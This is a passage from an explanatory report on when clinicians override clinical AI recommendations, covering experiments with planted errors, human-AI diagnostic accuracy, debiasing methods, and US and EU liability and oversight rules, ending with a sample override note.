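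Physicians were therefore about 2.9 times as likely to stop an unsafe recommendation as a safe one (83% versus 29%). The share of their overrides that reject unsafe advice also depends on how common unsafe advice is. A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe. If only 5 in 100 were, physicians who behaved in the same way would stop about 4 of the 5 unsafe recommendations and 28 of the 95 safe ones, so seven in eight of their overrides would reject safe advice. Overriding this often could still be worthwhile, because an extreme dose of vasopressor can kill, while safe doses of fluid vary so widely that a physician who rejects one will often choose another that is just as safe.

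The researchers also recorded where physicians looked, though the eye-tracking worked for only 19 of the 38. Physicians looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe, but no more often at the monitor, the chart or the mannequin. They had just assessed the patient, so they may have remembered what they had seen. Still, the result suggests that doctors often recognise odd advice by comparing it with their own plan, without going back to the patient to find out why it is odd.

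Colleagues had little influence. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse tried three times to change the physician's decision, but only two physicians, both junior, gave in and let the unsafe dose go ahead.

The physicians in the simulation had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients, both of which would have made them more careful. The unsafe doses were also extreme enough to stand out, whereas a wrong diagnosis or a misread mammogram can look reasonable. The gap between 83% here and the radiologists' results probably has more to do with how visible the errors were than with the doctors' skill.

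### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians sometimes reject good advice, though experiments that plant errors draw attention to those who trust the tool too much. Epocrates reports that algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow advice from a machine, appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts.

The clearest counts come from an exchange in *Nature Communications* about skin lesions. In the original study, doctors classified images as melanoma or harmless moles, first alone, then at least two weeks later with an AI's diagnosis, and later with the AI's explanation as well. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler argued that the study's overall accuracy figures obscured different kinds of error. In their reply, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) published the counts for 109 doctors.

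In this study, a true conflict is a case in which the AI was right and the doctor's first diagnosis, made without AI, was wrong. Of the 359 true conflicts, doctors still gave the wrong answer in 170 (47%) with the AI's diagnosis alone and in 160 (45%) with explanations. Explanations therefore prevented at most 10 errors, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In another 146 cases, the doctor had been right at first and the AI was wrong.

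| With the AI's diagnosis and explanation | AI right, doctor wrong at first | AI wrong, doctor right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor kept the first diagnosis | 160 | 82 |
| Doctor changed to the AI's | 199 | 64 |
| Total | 359 | 146 |

The earlier calculation with 100 invented cases can be repeated with these counts from real doctors. The doctors overrode the AI in 56% of the cases where it was wrong and 45% of those where it was right, a ratio of about 1.3. They could tell good advice from bad, but only slightly, and 82 of their 242 overrides were right. To do better than following the AI every time, they needed a ratio above 359/146, or about 2.5.

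Like the earlier sum, this one counts all errors as equally harmful. It also attributes every changed answer to the AI, although some doctors would have changed their answers after two weeks anyway. In 58 of the 853 cases where the doctor's first answer and the AI's were both right, the doctor still switched to a wrong answer later.

### Clinicians and AI together

In the same data, the AI made doctors more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone. The doctors classified 66% of the lesions correctly on their own and 73% with the AI and its explanations, while the AI alone classified about 80% correctly. At least one of them, the doctor or the AI, was right in 90% of cases, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 90% of the time.

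That ceiling would have been higher if the AI and the doctors had made unrelated mistakes. Both were wrong in 150 of the 1,508 cases, presumably because some lesions are hard for everyone. If their errors had been statistically independent, both would have been wrong in about 100. Wies and colleagues nevertheless call the doctors' and the AI's correctness independent, because the doctors made their first diagnoses without seeing the AI's.

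The results also differed by skill. The 15 doctors who had beaten the AI on their own fell from 87% to 81% once they had its help, while the weakest 20 rose from 47% to 64%. But the researchers grouped the doctors by their first results, which partly reflect luck, so the best would tend to do worse the second time and the weakest better, with or without AI. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that good doctors should ignore the AI.

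Wider reviews find much the same pattern. An analysis of 52 studies, which Gupta cites in his Hindustan Times article, found that clinicians using AI did 7 percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the human–AI teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. There is therefore reason to give clinicians the tool, but not to assume that their overrides improve on it.

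*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields and found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Pairing helped when people were better than the model at the task and hurt when the model was better. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, which Medical Economics summarises, goes further, suggesting that AI alone may soon give better care in some areas than physicians who use AI.

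That conclusion depends on people continuing to combine their judgment with the tool's as badly as they do now. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported the six-case trial in which physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) used the same cases and scoring with a customised version of GPT-4, which analysed each case separately from the clinician, then summarised where the two agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. Clinicians with this system scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. The AI alone had a median of about 90%, but its lead over the clinicians who used it was no longer statistically significant. The underlying model was no better, so the way the system presented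 disagreements probably explains much of the improvement.

Another approach is to combine independent diagnoses instead of asking one person to decide. According to analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers including Stefan Herzog of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that mixed groups of people and AI systems diagnosed most accurately, because each could compensate for the other's mistakes. The researchers used written cases, and few wards could gather several independent opinions for every patient.

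### Judging before seeing the output

The most common proposal for reducing automation bias is that clinicians form their own view before they see the tool's. Some evidence suggests that this order matters. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a researcher named Xu said that people who saw an AI's recommendation first deferred to it more, and that physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

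Deferring less helps only when the advice is wrong. If diagnosing before seeing the advice had made the skin doctors keep their own diagnosis 10 percentage points more often across all disagreements, they would have avoided about 15 errors and made about 36 new ones. A remedy therefore has to make clinicians more selective about which advice they reject, not just more likely to reject it.

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders directly in a randomised trial of 70 American clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Forty-three wrote down their own assessment before seeing the AI's, and 27 saw the AI's first. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but clinicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient. The AI was usually right, so deferring to it usually helped. The researchers didn't plant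 errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can't show how well either order protects against bad advice.

The study did find an unexpected problem with having clinicians judge first. They typed their assessments into the system before it gave its own, and its answers then tended to match theirs. In a sample of cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Some of the difference may come from how the clinicians' lists changed after they had seen the AI's. Still, a doctor who tells a chatbot what she thinks before asking for its opinion may get her own idea back and mistake it for confirmation.

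The doctor should write her assessment where the AI can't read it and give the tool only the facts of the case. This preserves two separate opinions to compare. It also gives her practice at diagnosis, which UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence* describes as a benefit of delaying the AI's output. Over years, that practice might matter more than a slightly higher score on today's cases, but nobody has measured it in these trials.

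### Prompts to reconsider

A warning that appears only when the tool is likely to be wrong could make clinicians more selective about which recommendations they override. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and the average rating from three language models of different families.

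Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, but the traffic light probably accounted for most of the improvement. In the income-prediction study, telling people a model's overall accuracy barely helped, and a physician can't use an overall figure to work out which three of six recommendations to doubt.

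The result may be better than routine use would produce, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. The three other models are unlikely to share a mistake that a person added to ChatGPT's answer, so they should detect it fairly easily. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, perhaps because the case is misleading, the other models may well make the same one and show a green light. A trial with naturally occurring errors would be a harder and more useful test.

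A hospital would also need to monitor how physicians respond to correct advice that is marked with an amber or red light. If the light is wrong too often, physicians will click past it as they do other alerts, or they will reject recommendations they should have accepted.

### Training

General training on AI is not enough, since physicians with 20 hours of it still made serious errors by following ChatGPT's advice. But all the physicians in that trial had the training, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

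Clinicians may not realise how much they need it. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of German trainees in general practice, one trainee said of AI answers, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Most of the trainees insisted that the decision remained theirs, though three recalled cases in which an answer had nearly swayed them. The physicians in the Pakistani trial were also free to ignore the AI, but that freedom doesn't protect someone who finds the wrong answer convincing.

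Training with known errors is more promising in theory. Trainees work through cases, some with faulty advice, and then learn which advice was faulty and what signs they should have noticed. Medical schools are beginning to try related exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attend a lecture on AI's limitations and then practice on a purpose-built chatbot application.

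Feedback alone probably won't be enough. The physicians in the experiments with the invented drug received feedback 60 times and still believed the labels, because nobody had told them which comparison to make. A useful exercise would have to point out what distinguished the faulty cases, such as a value in the wrong unit or a patient outside the tool's intended use. It should also include plenty of correct but surprising advice. A trainee who sees only planted errors will learn to distrust the tool, and the skin study suggests doctors already reject too much good advice.

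### Testing the triggers themselves

A list of override triggers is in effect a training aid of this kind. None of the experiments described here gave clinicians such a list, and no other known study has tested one. We therefore don't know whether the five triggers would improve overrides, leave them unchanged, or just give clinicians better-sounding reasons for the same ones.

Existing experiments are an imperfect guide because most gave the doctor and the AI the same information. A radiologist looking at the same mammogram as the software can't discover that the patient has a dialysis catheter or that someone entered the wrong weight. Most of the triggers concern such facts, so doctors might do better with them than the skin and mammography results suggest. But triggers take effort to check, and according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more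 to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. If so, clinicians would probably do better with triggers they can check in seconds, such as a wrong unit, than with judging whether a patient resembles those in the developers' data.

A fair trial would randomise clinicians to work with or without the list, on cases where the tool is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Triggers would have to appear in both kinds of case. If every patient with an outdated blood test also had a wrong recommendation, clinicians could score well by overriding whenever they found an old date, a habit that does harm when the error is trivial. Some wrong recommendations should have no trigger, to show whether clinicians with the list stop looking for problems once they have checked it.

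The researchers would then count overrides of wrong and correct recommendations separately. Sivaraman and colleagues warn against judging AI tools by measures such as trust and reliance alone, and the override rate has the same weakness. Suppose a tool is right nine times in ten, and a list raises overrides of wrong advice from 50% to 70% and overrides of correct advice from 20% to 30%. In every 100 recommendations, clinicians would catch 2 more errors but reject 9 more correct recommendations, and the researchers would miss those rejections if they counted only overrides of wrong advice.

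## Law, liability and the record of an override

A clinician who overrides a tool for a good reason may still have to defend the decision to an employer, a licensing board or a court. American and European rules generally let clinicians reject a tool's advice but give them little protection if they turn out to be wrong. This freedom is less useful if following the tool is always legally safer.

### What medical boards expect

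State medical boards license and can discipline doctors in the United States. Their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), adopted a position on AI in April 2024, titled *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The position isn't law, but a doctor can expect a board to ask the questions it raises.

Under this position, a doctor who uses AI must be able to give a reason for following its advice or for rejecting it. If she follows the advice without a reason, she may fall short of the standard of care (what a reasonably competent doctor would do in the circumstances) "no matter how positive the outcome may be". FSMB therefore judges both decisions by the doctor's reasons, the same test used to define a justified override.

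A doctor who departs from a tool's advice should document her rationale and be ready to defend it, while a doctor who follows the advice only needs to have a rationale ready. Both must record how they used the output. Poor records were the basis for 6% of boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

FSMB adds that the reason for disagreeing should generally be that the tool's advice would not uphold the standard of care. That rule is too narrow for Dr Parker's patient with the small lung clot. The patient's dread of a bleed is a good reason to override PE-TER, even though following its advice would also meet the standard. A board would probably accept that reason, since FSMB's document also calls for shared decisions with patients.

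When a tool is too complex for anyone to follow step by step, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) expects a doctor to offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how it reached its output, and to explain why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care. The doctor can justify the decision from the patient's chart and the guideline, but the interpretation of the tool may be little more than a guess, because a plausible explanation can be wrong.

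FSMB has since set up a workgroup to write a report and possibly model guidelines for boards. The group will focus on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision, according to *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*. The announcement included no members or deadline, so the 2024 position is still the one to use.

### The Right to Override Act

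The Right to Override Act (S. 2997), a U.S. Senate bill, would require employers to let health professionals override an AI output in a timely manner if, in the professional's own judgment at the time, the override is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. The professional must be acting within their scope of practice, meaning the work their licence allows. The bill doesn't require the professional's reasons to be good, so it would protect some overrides that aren't justified.

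Under the bill, an employer could not dismiss, discipline or demote someone for a protected override, or give them a worse schedule. The Labor Department could fine a violator up to $76,987, or ten times that for repeat violations, and the worker could also sue. The bill would have protected Melissa Beebe, the nurse who doubted the sepsis alert for a leukaemia patient, from discipline only if skipping the protocol's blood test was within her scope of practice, a question the bill doesn't settle.

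Employers would also have to set up an AI committee with at least as many non-managers as managers. It would include any union that represents the staff, meet at least quarterly and suggest improvements, which the employer would have to review.

The bill restricts what an employer can do with override data, which it defines as any data on whether professionals followed or departed from a tool's output. The employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing such data about an individual, or about a group so small that its members could be identified. There are exceptions for telling patients about decisions in their own care and for legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or other violations. Employers could still review how well the AI performs.

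These limits would make it harder for managers to rank nurses by how often they override the software. But they might also obstruct useful review. The panel that reviewed exceptions to quality measures, for example, had to read individual doctors' reasons. The bill doesn't define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a hospital could use such a panel to review overrides of AI.

The bill expressly does not shield professionals from malpractice or negligence claims over care provided through an override, and its exception for legal proceedings means a patient's lawyer could obtain the override data.

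In late August 2026, LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025) listed the bill as pending in the Senate health committee, with three Democratic sponsors and no action since its introduction on 9 October 2025. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027. The committee's Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, has released his own draft AI bill.

### Human oversight in the European Union

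The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between developers and the organisations that use their systems. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it.

Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). A nurse who needs a doctor's permission to dismiss an alert arguably lacks the authority, and a radiologist with a minute per scan arguably lacks the support. Hospitals must also monitor the system, keep its logs and, where they control the input data, make sure those data suit its purpose. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15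 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In an EU study, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations.

The EU has postponed these duties, which Dennstädt and colleagues give as enforceable from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, and the later one generally to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

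Even once they apply, these duties won't decide who pays an injured patient. Courts will still judge malpractice under each country's own law.

### Whether a clinician can review the basis

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a tool's reasoning helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration regulates the tool. Since 2016, federal law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. Another is that it must not analyse medical images, so the FDA regulates AI that reads scans even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

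The FDA's current guidance, revised in 2026, explains how the agency applies the test. Developers should describe in plain language what the tool is for, which inputs it needs, how its logic works, and what data and testing support it. A drug-interaction rule that cites its source passes easily. A sepsis model that shows only a score has much more difficulty passing, especially because its advice is time-critical.

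The test considers what the software allows a doctor to do, whether or not a busy doctor does it. If a tool meets all the conditions, the FDA doesn't review it before sale, and the clinician may be the first person outside the company to question its advice. If a tool fails because nobody can check its reasoning, the FDA may review it, but the clinician has less information for judging its advice when it seems wrong for a particular patient. The test doesn't determine whether the clinician should override the tool in either case.

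The regulatory boundary may move, because Cassidy's draft Senate bill would specify which AI products fall under the FDA and which under the government's health IT office. The draft is open for comment until 1 December (ExecutiveGov, *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*, 2026).

### What mock jurors decided

Courts have set few precedents on overriding AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the best-known experiment, which appeared in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. The researchers varied whether an AI system had been involved, what it had found, and whether participants learned its error rate.

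| What participants read about the brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI flagged it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a chest case in which a radiologist missed a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient's family. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case, so rejecting a correct flag made the mistake look worse.

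Telling jurors the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people assume that AI gets everything right until someone tells them otherwise. His explanation makes sense when the AI has flagged the bleed, because a juror who learns that most flags are false can see why a doctor might dismiss one. It fits less well with the table's third row, where the AI missed the bleed too. If the AI's negative results are rarely wrong, jurors may have concluded that the bleed was hard to see.

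Jurors also see a misleading sample of a doctor's overrides. Suppose a radiologist rejects 100 flags and is right about 95 of them. Only the other five patients have a missed bleed to sue over, so no jury hears about the 95 who avoided needless follow-up. A hospital that records how often its tool's flags are false could give jurors some of that context.

The same team later tested whether a radiologist who reads a scan twice is judged less harshly for an error. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty of care when he had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when he had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

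Forming a view before seeing the output may therefore help a doctor in court, even if it doesn't make her more accurate. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In this scenario, the patient suffered the same harm whether the radiologist did one reading or two. The second reading also takes time, and more than half of the participants still found against the radiologist.

All these figures reflect the opinions of individuals who read a short description. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most malpractice cases settle before trial. The percentages are better evidence of how people respond when a doctor disagrees with AI than of the doctor's chance of losing a lawsuit.

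### When the tool's advice is unconventional

Disputes can arise over treatment decisions as well as missed diagnoses. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) had participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

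The averages for 1,202 American adults are easier to interpret when arranged by the dose the patient received:

| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's agreement added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and the standard dose added 0.29 points whatever the AI recommended. When the AI recommends the nonstandard dose, the doctor can gain only one of these advantages, so accepting the advice scores only 0.13 points higher than rejecting it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found the same two influences in an earlier experiment with 2,000 Americans.

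A doctor who rejects unconventional advice and gives standard care therefore has little to fear from the disagreement itself. Her position is weakest when she rejects advice that follows the guideline, because her decision then departs from both the tool and the guideline. Even then, participants leaned towards calling the decision reasonable, with an average rating above the midpoint of 4.

German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 doctors at four German university hospitals. These doctors rated accepting standard advice 0.72 points higher than rejecting it. For nonstandard advice the gap was about 0.28 points, which the researchers call statistically equivalent to no difference. But its 90% confidence interval runs up to 0.67, so German experts might favour a doctor who follows the AI's nonstandard advice.

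### Does liability push clinicians to follow positive findings?

Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, believes that it does. He told Penn State Health News that disagreeing with AI is too risky for radiologists, and that patients suffer the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests as a result. The thyroid specialist who orders a biopsy of what he thinks is a harmless cyst would be an example.

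Fear of a lawsuit could lower a doctor's treatment threshold. The earlier patient, whose chance of sepsis was just under 8%, fell below the 10% threshold, which assumes that the benefit of treatment is nine times its harm. But suppose the doctor also fears being sued for missing a case, and gives this fear a weight of 10 on a scale where the harm of needless treatment is 1 and the benefit of needed treatment is 9. Her personal threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9 + 10), or 5%, so she treats a patient who would probably be better off without the drug.

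Most of that pressure would exist without AI. If the fear of a lawsuit is proportional to the share of mock jurors who side with the patient, it would be 10 × 56/73, or about 7.7 units, when no tool had flagged anything. At the same 8% risk, the doctor's threshold would be 1/(1 + 9 + 7.7), or about 5.6%, and she would still treat. (The units are invented, and the sum assumes that a flag doesn't make a lawsuit more likely. It might, because a lawyer who finds one in the record has a stronger case.)

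AI results also seem to hurt a doctor's defence more than they help it. Rejecting a correct flag raised the share siding with the patient by about 17 points compared with having no AI, whereas an AI that also missed the bleed lowered it by only about 6. A negative result is thus a weak defence, and a doctor who orders a test despite one takes little legal risk. In diagnosis, liability probably leads doctors to order more tests, by following the tool's flags and overriding some of its negative results. None of these experiments included a patient harmed by a needless test, so they can't show how strongly jurors would blame a doctor for following a false flag.

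There is little evidence that clinicians act on this pressure. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress for more than 52% of breast radiologists. However, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* found that only 2 of 65 radiologists trusted their AI tool when it conflicted with their first impression. Radiologists could still be practicing defensive medicine, since they can distrust a flag and recommend another scan in case it is right. A better test would compare how often doctors order follow-up for similar flagged patients in places with different malpractice laws.

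### Who else might pay

On 9 November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy calling for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. Under the AMA's proposal, hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for the harm its errors cause. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the protection would extend to physicians who decline to follow a tool's recommendation.

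The AMA represents the doctors who would benefit, but it has a point about control. In one of its examples, a tool makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the physician cannot verify the inputs. At present, contracts can leave such risks with the doctor. In an Alabama case over a patient's death, the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that in October the AMA also criticised contract terms that make customers cover a vendor's legal costs.

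Protecting doctors who reject advice is harder to justify. A law that covered every rejection would protect a doctor who dismissed a drug-interaction alert without reading it. Limiting the law to reasonable rejections would require courts to examine the doctor's reasons, which they already do in malpractice cases. If the problem is that jurors treat disagreement with AI as a fault in itself, telling them the tool's error rate is a narrower remedy.

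The AMA's separate framework for AI agents, published on 13 October, suggests a better principle. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it assigns accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risk and ability to prevent harm. On that basis, a doctor would answer for a wrong weight that she could have checked in seconds, while the hospital or vendor would answer for a fault like the outdated amiodarone code, which suppressed thousands of alerts without anyone noticing.

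### Writing the note

A clinician can't avoid scrutiny by leaving an override out of the notes. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images. If the radiologist's report doesn't mention a finding the AI flagged, a lawyer can argue that she never considered it. A written reason for the override at least shows that she did. Neither radiology experiment tested whether a written reason would change jurors' minds.

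Doctors don't have time to write a full note for every override. At two minutes each, notes for 60 overrides a day would take two hours. Most overrides will have to be recorded with only a reason code, and doctors should write full notes when a mistake could seriously harm the patient. They should write the note before they know the outcome, because record systems log the time of each entry and a reason first recorded after the harm will look like an excuse.

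The note below is for the breathless patient with crackles, whose details are invented. It gives facts that a colleague could check and names someone to review the decision while there is still time to change it.

| Part of the note | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the tool said | 14:10. Pneumonia risk 5%. Advises no antibiotics. |
| Trigger | Examination contradicts the tool: fine crackles at the base of the right lung. |
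| Evidence checked | Crackles persist after coughing. Dr Lee heard them too, without knowing the first finding or the score. The tool's inputs are today's vital signs and blood tests, all correct for this patient. They don't include chest findings. |
| Action | Rejected the advice. Explained why to the patient, who agrees. Checked allergies, gave the first antibiotic dose at 14:40 and requested a chest X-ray. |
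| Follow-up | Dr Shah will review the X-ray and the patient by 18:00 and decide whether to continue the antibiotic. |
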